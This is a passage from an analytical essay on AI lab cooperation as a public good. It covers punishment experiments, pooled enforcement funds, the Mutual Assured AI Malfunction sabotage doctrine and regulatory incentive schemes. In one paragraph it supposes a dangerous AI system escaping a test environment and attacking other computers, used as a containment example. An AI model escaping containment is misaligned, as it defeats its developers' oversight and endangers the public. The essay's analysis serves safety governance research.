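*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the idea of a public good fits AI safety. One difficulty is that kinds of safety work differ in structure.

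The benefit of publishing alignment methods, which are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, depends mostly on the best contribution. One method that works is more useful than five that almost work, and every lab can read about it. Inventing it requires one capable, funded team, and rivals, including Chinese labs, could benefit without joining any agreement. But a published method protects the public only if labs use it. If it slows training or makes products worse, a lab may skip it and cause an accident, so the public's protection depends on the weakest contribution.

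When several labs have similarly dangerous models, security against theft depends on the least secure lab. A thief who wants a model that can write powerful hacking tools needs to steal only one and will probably choose the least protected. A security agreement therefore has to include every lab with such a model, but it can leave out labs whose models are much less capable. If one developer lets anyone download an equally capable model, the other labs' security no longer keeps that capability from criminals.

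Varian also considers a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. A lab compares the cost of security with its own losses if a model is stolen, but much of the damage would fall on other people. A government trying to steal the model may value it more than the lab values protecting it, even if the harm to the public would justify a much stronger defence.

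Containing a dangerous system, such as one that might escape a test environment and attack other computers, also depends mostly on the weakest lab, though better containment at other labs still helps. Suppose four labs each have a 1% chance of an escape in a year, a fifth has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one escape is 23%. If the four careful labs eliminated their own risk entirely, that chance would fall only to 20%. If the fifth lab reached the others' standard, it would fall to 4.9%. The careful labs would do better to spend their next safety budget on helping the fifth.

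Felstead lists shared computing power among the ways labs could cooperate, partly because it would support smaller labs and make their safety testing faster. That help is most valuable when the weak lab lacks resources. Liability or regulation would do more if the lab has the resources but little to lose from an accident, since it could use the extra computing power to train a bigger model.

Willing labs can therefore start an agreement on alignment research without the others, but an agreement on containment has to include even the least willing lab.

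### When shared safety work helps a rival

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable or profitable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique helps models follow instructions and avoid harmful replies, and also makes them better products.

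Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival state. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They rate each risk for four areas of research:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
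| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and shared protocols to be safer areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on any of the four. Verification means checking a claim a developer has made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The parties can limit a check to facts they have agreed to disclose. The main danger is that a rival helping to design the verification system might hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest publishing the system's code and paying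 people to find such flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an accident or what a lab should do when a model proves dangerous. They mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Labs could even agree on standards for protecting models against theft without revealing their own defences, which matters because overall protection against theft depends on the lab with the weakest defences.

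Evaluations are riskier because testers often have to find ways to bring out a model's full abilities. Telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may also reveal some of that knowledge. Developers could use shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, to train dangerous models as well as to test safe ones.

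These ratings are expert judgements about broad areas and don't account for benefits. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little new. A method that solved a hard alignment problem might be worth more to everyone, even if it also helped a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

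The benefits matrix shows how much an agreement can help rivals before it fails. In the earlier example of three labs with mutual benefits of 0.6, suppose sharing raises the leading lab's cost from 1 to 1.3 per unit because it helps the other two catch up. The leader's two entries then fall to 0.46, and the largest eigenvalue falls from 1.2 to 1.10. Everyone can still gain if the leader does about 0.84 units of safety work for every unit each rival does. The agreement fails only when the leader's cost reaches 1.8.

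If three equally capable labs help one another advance, much of the competitive effect cancels out, because each gains about as much from the others as it gives them. But all three move faster, which could leave less time for safety work and expose people outside the agreement to more risk. A calculation of the labs' own gains would not include that risk.

Labs already have a commercial reason to do alignment work that improves their products. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that governments and other institutions acting in the public interest should specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Labs are most likely to neglect work with little commercial value, and when such work reveals nothing sensitive, they can also share it with the least harm to their competitive position.

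## Punishment by rivals

A lab that leaves safety work to its rivals loses nothing unless someone penalizes it. Rivals can do this through peer punishment, in which one player penalizes another at some loss to itself. A punisher can stay careful and penalize only the free rider, whereas a lab that responds to carelessness by becoming careless itself makes everyone less safe.

### Why people pay to punish

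*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a 1996 experiment that added a second stage to the four-player money game from the first section. Players saw what each of the others had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Taking away 10% of a player's earnings cost 1 unit, taking half cost 9 and taking everything cost 30. The 112 students played ten rounds with this option and ten without it. Some stayed in the same group, and the rest joined a new one every round.

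| Average gift out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment | Last round, without | Last round, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players who cared only about money would never punish somebody they did not expect to meet again, because any improvement in that person's behaviour would benefit other people. Students punished anyway, even in the last round and in another version of the experiment where nobody met the same person twice, probably because they were angry. When another 33 people imagined meeting a group member who had given 2 units while everyone else gave about 16, they rated their anger at 5.7 out of 7 on average. Executives get angry too, but they have to justify their spending to shareholders, so labs may punish less readily than students.

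In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Those that stayed together overtook the groups without punishment by the fourth round, while those that were reshuffled took nine rounds. By the last round, the ability to punish had raised earnings by roughly 20% in the groups that stayed together and 10% in the reshuffled groups.

### One round in numbers

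Suppose three players each give all 20 of their units and the fourth keeps everything. Each unit a player spends on punishment takes 3 from the target, a ratio that later experimenters often used.

| | Each giver earns | The free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Each giver spends 2 | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| Each giver spends 4 | 20 | 8 | 68 |

The group would have earned 128 if all four had given everything and 80 if all four had kept everything. So when each giver spends 4 units on punishment, three-quarters of the money still goes into the pot, but the group ends up poorer than if nobody had given or punished.

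The milder punishment is a better investment. The free rider gets 26 units instead of the 32 it would have earned by giving, so it has a reason to give next time. The group loses 24 units in this round but gains 12 in every later round in which all four give, so it recovers the cost after two such rounds. If the free rider still doesn't give and the others continue to punish it, the group never recovers the cost.

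### Leaving the punishing to others

Punishing a free rider is itself a public good, because all three givers benefit if the free rider reforms. If two of the givers spend 3 units each on punishment, the free rider loses 18 as before. The two punishers earn 21 and the third giver earns 24. Cooperating while leaving the punishment to others is called second-order free riding.

Punishment can still happen in a small group. A giver acting alone could spend 5 units to take 15 from the free rider, more than the 12 the free rider gained by not giving. If the free rider then gave everything, the punisher would earn 8 more in each later round and recover the 5 units after one. Each giver would prefer that someone else paid, but would pay if no one else were going to. This is the game of chicken again, and all three givers may wait for one another. Labs could wait longer, because a lab that spends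 money or time punishing a competitor falls behind the rivals that don't.

### When cooperators become targets

The first experiments took place in Switzerland, where punishers mostly went after free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each unit of punishment took 3 from its target. Here are the average gifts in six of the cities:

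| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed less in how harshly students punished free riders than in how often they punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call the latter antisocial punishment. Students contributed less in cities where it was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90).

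Revenge is one likely motive for punishing cooperators. Students spent more on it after being punished themselves in the previous round. They never learned who had punished them, so they may have targeted the generous players, who were the most likely to punish free riders. Others may have wanted to finish ahead of the group, since a punisher lost only a third as much as the target. Labs are also trying to finish ahead of each other, so this second motive should worry anyone who hopes they will discipline each other.

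Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. The data come from sixteen groups of students, which is not enough to establish why. But if punishment works only when people agree on what counts as misconduct, the labs are poorly placed to use it, because they have not agreed on what pace of development is too fast.

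### Hitting back

In the experiments described so far, players could not retaliate against a punishment until the next round, and even then they had to guess who had punished them. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate immediately against those who had punished them. They did so for about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did when nobody could punish at all.

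An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports figures for groups that stayed together. The average contribution was 3.5 units without punishment, 8.4 when players could punish and retaliate, and 14.8 when they could punish but not retaliate. The first two averages come from only six groups, and the third from only three. Only 30% of players raised their contribution after being punished, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's groups.

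The worked round shows why a fairly small risk of retaliation matters. The lone punisher spent 5 units and recovered them after one round. If the free rider spends 5 units to retaliate, the punisher loses another 15 and needs three rounds of full cooperation to break even. A lab would find retaliation easier than the students did, because it usually knows which rival criticised it or hired its staff.

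Communication may help. In a similar experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. Time may also help, although the evidence is mixed. Caisl (2013), in *Fragmented Networks and Sustainable Cooperation in Public Good Experiments*, cites work in which punishment made groups richer in the long run, but Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to have this effect once players can retaliate.

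*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) tests whether punishing benefits the punisher. In the experiment, 104 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. In some sessions, they could also punish the other player, paying 1 unit to take away 4.

| Benefit of cooperating, for a cost of 1 | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment |
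|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% |

Average earnings did not change significantly, because the fines and the cost of imposing them offset the gains. The students who punished most tended to earn least, and in the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. Successful players usually responded to defection by defecting. Dreber and colleagues checked whether low earners had simply met worse partners, and found that low earners were also more likely to punish when a partner defected.

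The result applies better to some of the labs' dealings than to others. In a two-player game, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the defector, much as a lab does when it stops sharing test results with one unreliable partner. But if OpenAI responded to a careless rival by loosening its own containment, it would endanger everyone. Punishing a rival instead of withdrawing cooperation is more useful in the second case, where withdrawal does more damage.

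### Who can reach whom

In *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games*, Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) let all players see what the others contributed but allowed them to punish only those they had ties to. Contributions were highest when every player could punish every other. The arrangement of the ties mattered more than the total amount of punishment players could hand out. In an earlier version of the study, *Broken punishment networks in public goods games*, contributions collapsed in groups with missing ties, even when the group as a whole could punish as much as a fully connected one.

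A missing tie may matter because it leaves fewer people who can punish a free rider, and giving the remaining neighbours more power to punish doesn't help if they choose not to use it. Yet the earlier version found no difference in overall efficiency between the networks, so the complete networks, which produced more than the sparse ones, must have lost most of their extra gains to punishment.

Other experimenters limited what players could see as well as whom they could punish. Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*, found that different arrangements of ties produced distinct patterns of behaviour, and Boosey and Isaac (2016) studied lopsided networks of this kind. Caisl varied both limits and concluded that the degree of fragmentation in the network matters a great deal. An evaluator whose reports reached every lab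 would make information flow among them less fragmented, even if no lab gained a new way to penalise another.

### Penalties in the race game

In a race, a developer can punish a rival by slowing it down instead of taking its money. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds such penalties to the race game described earlier, in which carelessness spreads when the probability of disaster, p, is between about 0.33 and 0.78. When a careful developer sees its rival skip precautions, it slows both the rival and itself from the next round on.

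Suppose both sides lose the same amount of speed, a. If the prize is large, careful punishers do better than careless developers against an even mix of the two when

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where s is the speed of a careless developer, W is the number of steps to the finish and r = (W − a)/(s − a) is the number of rounds that the slowed developer needs. With s = 1.5 and W = 100, this gives:

| Speed each side loses | Punisher's speed | Careless rival's speed | Careful punishers do better when p is above |
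|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

A negative speed means a developer loses progress it has already made. The bottom row covers the whole dilemma zone because neither developer ever finishes.

In the middle rows, the penalty works only because the model counts earnings per round. When each side loses 1 unit of speed, the punisher stops completely, while its careless rival still wins the whole prize, but in 198 rounds instead of 67. Because the prize takes three times as long to win, the model counts it as worth a third as much. A lab that expected a lasting lead might not mind the delay if nobody could overtake it. Equal penalties would then deter it only if they stopped it completely.

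Penalties that slow the punisher only a little are more effective, sometimes too effective. If a punisher gives up 0.1 of its own speed to cut a careless rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race, and careful punishers take over even when p is only 0.1. But at that level of risk, developers earn 69 per round if all are careless and 51 if all are careful. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because it suppresses innovation that would have left the developers, though not necessarily the public, better off.

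In simulations by Han and colleagues, rewards avoid this problem. If a developer gives up 0.5 of its own speed to make a careful partner faster by 1, the point at which caution prevails falls from 0.78 to 0.67. But rewards also suffer from second-order free riding, because careful developers that accept help and give none always do better than those that give it. Han and colleagues favour rewards while the danger is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high. For AI, rewards have a further drawback that the model leaves out, since speeding up careful labs leaves less time for safety research.

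They also assume that only careful developers punish. They acknowledge that companies may slow a competitor just to get ahead, for instance with a cyberattack, which would be the equivalent of antisocial punishment in a development race.

### What labs and states can do to each other

| Penalty | What the target loses | What the punisher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism, or reports to regulators and journalists | Customers, recruits and goodwill | Little, unless the target answers in kind |
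| Refusing to share safety findings | Warnings and methods | The target's findings, and some safety |
| Hiring staff away | People and time | Salaries, though it gains the staff |
| Export limits | Chips and machines | Sales |
| Attacks on data centres | Computing power | Possibly a great deal, if the target retaliates |

Criticizing a rival takes so little effort that second-order free riding, in which each lab leaves the punishing to others, is not much of an obstacle. But a lab can criticize a careful competitor just as easily as a careless one, and customers may be unable to tell whether the criticism is deserved. An evaluator's report would make an accusation more credible.

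A lab that refuses to share safety findings with a careless rival makes an accident at that rival more likely, and the accident could harm everyone. The lab would do better to keep sending safety warnings and withhold something of commercial value, such as cloud computing or technical help. If several labs agreed on a boycott, the antitrust law described earlier would also apply.

Hiring away a rival's researchers is the closest match to the race game's penalty that does little harm to the punisher, since it slows the rival and can speed up the lab that hires them. For the same reason, labs do it whether or not the rival is careless, so the rival can't clearly tell that it is being punished for carelessness. It can even backfire if the most safety-minded researchers leave first, because the careless lab then loses the people most likely to make it careful.

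Governments can do far more damage to a lab than rival labs can. But American export controls slow Chinese labs whether they are careful or not, so they give those labs no reason to take more care. The controls would work as punishment for carelessness only if they loosened when a lab accepted inspection or kept to an agreed pace. The American government would then have to give up some of its lead in return for safety.

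### Deterrence by sabotage

The most drastic proposal relies on threats against the projects themselves. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced AI capable of dominating that power, and that if each side knows this, neither has much to gain from racing for the lead. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

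The threats would escalate in steps. A state could begin with spying, then covertly sabotage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

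A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would succeed if left alone, σ the chance that sabotage would stop it, D the damage if it succeeded and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

q × σ × D > C.

If D is 100, C is 20 and σ is 0.5, a state should attack when it thinks the project's chance of success, q, is above 40%. If the rival spreads its training over many hidden sites and σ falls to 0.15, no estimate of q would justify an attack, so the threat is no longer credible.

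Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government might not know how close a rival's AI project was to success, or whether sabotage would set it back for long. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that intelligence services can get inside AI companies and that large data centres are hard to hide. Their reply is stronger for computing power than for algorithms, since a research breakthrough may not require any new buildings.

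Another objection is that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, so it may act on a false alarm, whereas under mutual assured destruction each side can wait because it could still retaliate after an attack. Defenders can correctly answer that covert sabotage falls well short of bombing, and that states will be tempted to use it whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. But a government that finds its most valuable AI project damaged may consider the attack more serious than its rival does.

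The threat of sabotage also gives developers little reason to be cautious. China would have nearly as much reason to sabotage a careful American project as a careless one, because the United States could still use a safe system to dominate China. The American project might respond by moving faster, hiding its work and keeping inspectors out. The threat would encourage care only if a state could avoid sabotage by accepting limits that its rival could verify.

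## Punishment by a shared institution

Labs that hesitate to punish a rival on their own could pay in advance for an institution that punishes for all of them. Researchers call this pool punishment. Players pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, and whoever runs the fund fines those who do. A county similarly pays its sheriff even in a year without crime.

Paying into a punishment fund in advance has a cost even when everyone cooperates, while peer punishment costs nothing until someone free rides. But advance payment shows who is contributing to punishment. Under peer punishment, as long as nobody free rides, a player who would punish looks the same as one who would leave it to others. A fund has a list of payers, so it can fine people who don't pay into it as well as free riders.

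### A fund that fines people for not funding it

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared the two systems in a model. Each of five players can give 1 unit, which triples and goes to the other four in equal shares. A player can also pay 0.7 into a fund, and each payer adds 0.7 to the fine on every offender. Anyone can stay out of the game and earn 1. If the other four players give and also pay into the fund, the fifth earns:

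| The fifth player | Fund fines only those who give nothing | Fund also fines those who don't pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives and pays into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Gives but doesn't pay into the fund | 2 | −0.8 |
| Gives nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, the fifth player does best by giving and letting the others pay for enforcement. The others have the same incentive, so the fund ends up empty. In the second column, paying is the best choice, but everyone earns only 1.3, whereas a group that cooperated under the threat of peer punishment would earn 2.

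Sigmund and colleagues then simulated 100 players who copied higher earners and occasionally tried something new. If new behaviour is very rare and players always copy whoever earns more, their formulas give these results:

| Punishment on offer | Cooperators who don't help punish go free | The system penalises them too |
|---|---|---|
| Peers only | Peer punishers 94% | Peer punishers 94% |
| Fund only | Fund payers 14% | Fund payers almost 100% |
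| Both | Peer punishers 95%, fund payers 0.3% | Fund payers almost 100% |

Peer punishment costs players less than the fund does, but it breaks down from time to time. Cooperators who don't punish others gradually become more common because nothing exposes them, and eventually free riders take over. The fund prevents this by fining the first player who stops paying into it.

How the fund gets started is harder to explain. With these numbers, a free rider gains by giving and paying only if at least three others already pay. Letting players leave the game solves this problem. When everyone free rides, each earns 0, so players drop out to earn 1. If two players then give and pay, they earn 1.3 each, and the dropouts copy them. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, free riders took over permanently.

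Labs are closer to the compulsory game, because a lab that leaves an agreement still faces the danger that its rivals create. They would probably need a government or a few determined companies to start the fund. The model explains better why such a fund would last than why anyone would set it up.

### Students who paid for a police force

Toshio Yamagishi ran the first experiment of this kind in Japan in 1986. Members of four-person groups could pay into a fund used to fine whoever contributed least to the common good. People who distrusted the others gave less when there were no fines, but they were more willing to pay for fines. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and got the same main results. This is mildly encouraging for the labs, because distrust may make them more willing to pay for an enforcer.

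Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested Sigmund and colleagues' predictions directly in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*. They put 100 volunteers in groups of five, and eight of the groups could use both kinds of punishment. In each of 25 rounds, a player could take a safe €0.40 or join a game that multiplied contributions of €0.50 by 3.1. Players could pay €0.50 into a "police" fund before they saw who had contributed, or €0.50 afterwards for each person they chose to punish. Each payment took €1 from the offender.

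From round 11, the punishment also fell on contributors who did not punish. In the last ten rounds, most of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time on average, and players hardly ever punished one another directly. If everyone contributed and nobody punished, each player would earn €1.05 a round, but only €0.55 if everyone also paid for the police. In the groups that had only a police fund, earnings fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51, once the fund fined people who didn't pay for it.

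All these groups played the version without the extra fines first, so some of the change could have come from experience. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, avoided this problem by giving the two versions to different groups. In Vienna, 238 students played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before each round, every student chose a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a fund, or no game.

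| | Fund ignores people who don't pay into it | Fund fines them too |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Groups that never settled | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Payments to the fund by those who chose its game | 54 of 1,149 | 3,155 of 3,174 |
| Choices to contribute to the common good | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Zhang and colleagues counted a group as settled if most of its members chose the same game in each of the last ten rounds. When the fund wasn't used to punish people who didn't pay into it, 56% of students' choices went to the peer-punishment game, 20% to the fund, 12% to the game without punishment and 13% to no game.

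When the fund fined non-payers, its members earned almost the same as people in the peer-punishment game (4.46 units a round against 4.49). The fund spread the cost of punishment evenly, but in the peer game those who punished earned 3.78, while those who contributed and left the punishing to others earned 4.77.

### Moving to the group with sanctions

In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 participants, in seven groups of 12, choose which rules to play under. In each of 30 rounds, players joined either a community whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. Each community multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the total among them.

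| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average gift out of 20, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. It was weaker in Oxford, where only 64% of players ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Warsaw, where the difference in earnings was not statistically significant.

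The finding is solid, but it is weaker evidence for punishment by a shared institution than the word "sanctioning" in the title suggests, because the members did the punishing themselves. The players who moved also left the free riders with a nearly empty pot. Labs that formed a strict club could not cut off free riders this way, because a careless lab outside the club would still benefit from the members' caution.

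### When people preferred to punish one another

*Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) provides the most useful evidence on cost. In groups of five, 260 students in Copenhagen voted on how to enforce contributions to a common pot. Each student received 20 points a round and could gain another 20 if everyone contributed everything. Formal sanctions automatically fined people for each point they kept, and if a majority voted for this system, everyone had to pay for it. It cost each player 2 points a round in some groups (10% of the possible gain) and 8 points in others (40%). The fine was either large enough to make keeping points unprofitable or too small.

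In the last of six votes, the groups chose between formal sanctions and peer punishment. When formal sanctions cost little and carried a large fine, 57% chose them. In the other three versions, most groups chose peer punishment, including about two-thirds when formal sanctions carried a large fine but cost 8 points.

A selfish player who expected everyone else to be selfish would also have voted for the expensive system, since it costs 8 points and makes a gain of 20 possible. But students contributed about 11 points each even without sanctions, and earned 31. Under the large formal fine they contributed about 19 and earned 39, which the system's 8-point cost reduced to 31, so they gained nothing from it.

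Peer punishment became more popular with experience. At first, about 80% of groups preferred no sanctions to peer punishment, but by the fourth vote at least half of the groups in every version chose peer punishment. In the second half of the experiment, peer punishment gave better value than formal sanctions in all four versions.

Students therefore preferred peer punishment when the institution was expensive, when its fines were too weak, or, in the Vienna experiment, when it let people avoid paying for it. Peer punishment was also safer in the experiments than it would be among labs, which can easily retaliate. Markussen and colleagues made retaliation difficult by not telling players who had punished them, and Zhang and colleagues ruled it out.

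Most of the players in these experiments were individuals, whereas labs are organisations. In Kamei and Tabero (2022), *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, teams that voted on formal and peer sanctions behaved more efficiently than individuals. A lab's board weighing the cost of an inspectorate might therefore choose better than a single student would.

### Mistaken accusations

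In these experiments, the record of who had contributed was always correct. An inspector at a lab could miss a real breach or accuse a careful lab. Suppose the inspector catches a breach with probability d and wrongly reports a careful lab with probability e. A lab that saves k by cutting corners is deterred only if the fine is larger than

k/(d − e).

If a lab gains k = 10 by being careless and the inspector is always right, a fine just above 10 is enough to deter carelessness. If the inspector accuses careless labs with probability d = 0.6 and careful labs with probability e = 0.1, the fine has to exceed 20, and a careful lab loses more than 2 on average to mistaken fines. If the inspector accuses careful and careless labs equally often, no fine deters carelessness.

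An institution can reduce these errors by combining several judgments before it acts. Suppose four observers each judge a lab independently, with the same 60% and 10% probabilities. They could be four rivals, each imposing its own penalty, or four inspectors whose institution issues a fine only if at least two report a breach.

| | Four rivals acting separately | Institution that needs two reports |
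|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careless lab pays a penalty | 97% | 82% |
| Chance that a careful lab pays a penalty | 34% | 5% |
| Penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 | 5 from each rival | 13 in total |
| Careful lab's average loss to mistakes | 2 | 0.7 |

The rivals miss fewer breaches than the institution does, but they penalise a careful lab about a third of the time, and that lab may well retaliate. The institution's advantage disappears if its inspectors all make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all rely on documents the lab chose.

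Mistakes also make peer punishment more costly. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, peer punishment without mistakes costs a fully cooperative group nothing, while the fund costs five players a total of 3.5 units a round. But a mistaken punishment costs the punisher and the target 0.7 units each. If every player wrongly punished each of the others in one round out of eight, peer punishment would cost as much on average as the fund, before counting the fund's errors.

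### Promises with penalties attached

A fund that fines every careless developer can over-regulate low-risk races, just as penalties imposed by rivals can. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies an institution that punishes only broken promises. Two developers can agree to take precautions, and the institution slows down a developer that breaks the agreement. It does not punish a developer that refuses to sign, but a rival that was willing to sign will then be careless too.

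The payoffs from the earlier race show why this works. When p, the probability of disaster, is 0.5, a careless developer earns 76.2 against a careful rival. By refusing to sign, it loses that careful rival and earns only 38.5, compared with 51 if both sign and keep their word. If signing costs almost nothing, it pays whenever

51 > 77 × (1 − p),

or when p is above 0.34. This is also the point at which the developers as a group do better by being careful, so nobody has to estimate the risk correctly in order to set the rules.

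The penalty still has to deter developers from signing and then cheating. If the institution cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 after the first round, the careful rival wins. But if it cuts the speed only to 1, matching the rival's, the cheat keeps its half-step lead and finishes first. In the simulations, the smaller penalty prevented less carelessness.

Han and colleagues assume that the institution costs nothing and makes no mistakes, and model only two developers at a time. With five labs, one refusal would either release the other four from their promises or leave them to lose to the lab that refused. The threat behind the agreement is also dangerous, because willing labs respond to a refusal by cutting corners themselves.

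### Paying regulators to find problems

Governments could also license private regulators and make AI companies hire them, an arrangement known as a regulatory market. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay these regulators. Thorough regulators would rarely earn a bounty for catching unsafe companies, because companies learn which regulators are thorough and behave well when they face one.

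Suppose thorough inspection costs 4, the government pays 10, and companies are careful only when their regulator is thorough:

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for catching an unsafe company | −4 | 0 |
| 10 always, unless the regulator missed a breach | 6 | 0 |

Under the bounty, regulators do better by being lax, and companies then cut corners. Bova and colleagues recommend the second scheme, vigilant incentives, which depends on the government finding out about missed breaches. With these numbers, regulators do better by being thorough only if more than 40% of missed breaches are discovered. For a danger that becomes visible rarely, or only in a catastrophe, the government would need to run its own spot checks.

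### A broker that taxes cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a broker meant to work without a government. The broker would help labs share computing power, data and research, charge them a fee and spend the money on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm that a deal does to others. A deal does harm by speeding up both labs, which leaves less time for safety research before they deploy their systems.

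Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which players may deploy a system at an expected loss because they fear coming second. The fee is

λ × e^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ,

where λ is the speed of safety research, τ is the time spent on it before deployment, D is the damage from a disaster, k − 1 is the proportional gain in value from the deal, and μ is the rate at which the labs' projects grow in value. Labs use the broker if the fee is lower than both their gain and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. One that goes around the broker loses access to future deals.

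Kapelko proves that the fund eventually makes AI safe enough to remove the range in which players deploy at a loss, if the research it pays for does little to advance capabilities. If too much of the research helps capabilities, the plan fails no matter how many deals are arranged. The broker would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate little with models' general ability.

The weak point is the assumption that labs gain far more from a deal than they pay in fees. The gain is (k − 1) times the combined value of the two projects, so k − 1 cancels out, and the labs take part only if

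combined value > 2λ × e^(−λτ) × D/μ.

Suppose a year of safety research gives an 80% chance of a safe system and the projects grow in value by 10% a year. Labs would then make deals at the correct fee only if the two projects were worth more than six times the damage from a disaster. That could be true for a moderate accident, but for a catastrophe the correct fee would stop the deals and leave the broker with no income. A lower fee would attract labs but subsidise the race.

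The threat of exclusion may also be weak. The five American labs form only ten pairs, and two labs that have met through the broker could then deal with each other directly. Kapelko answers that every new deal needs its own contracts and checks, which the broker can provide more cheaply. This is plausible, but lawyers and auditors sell the same services without charging a tax.

### Inspectors without fines

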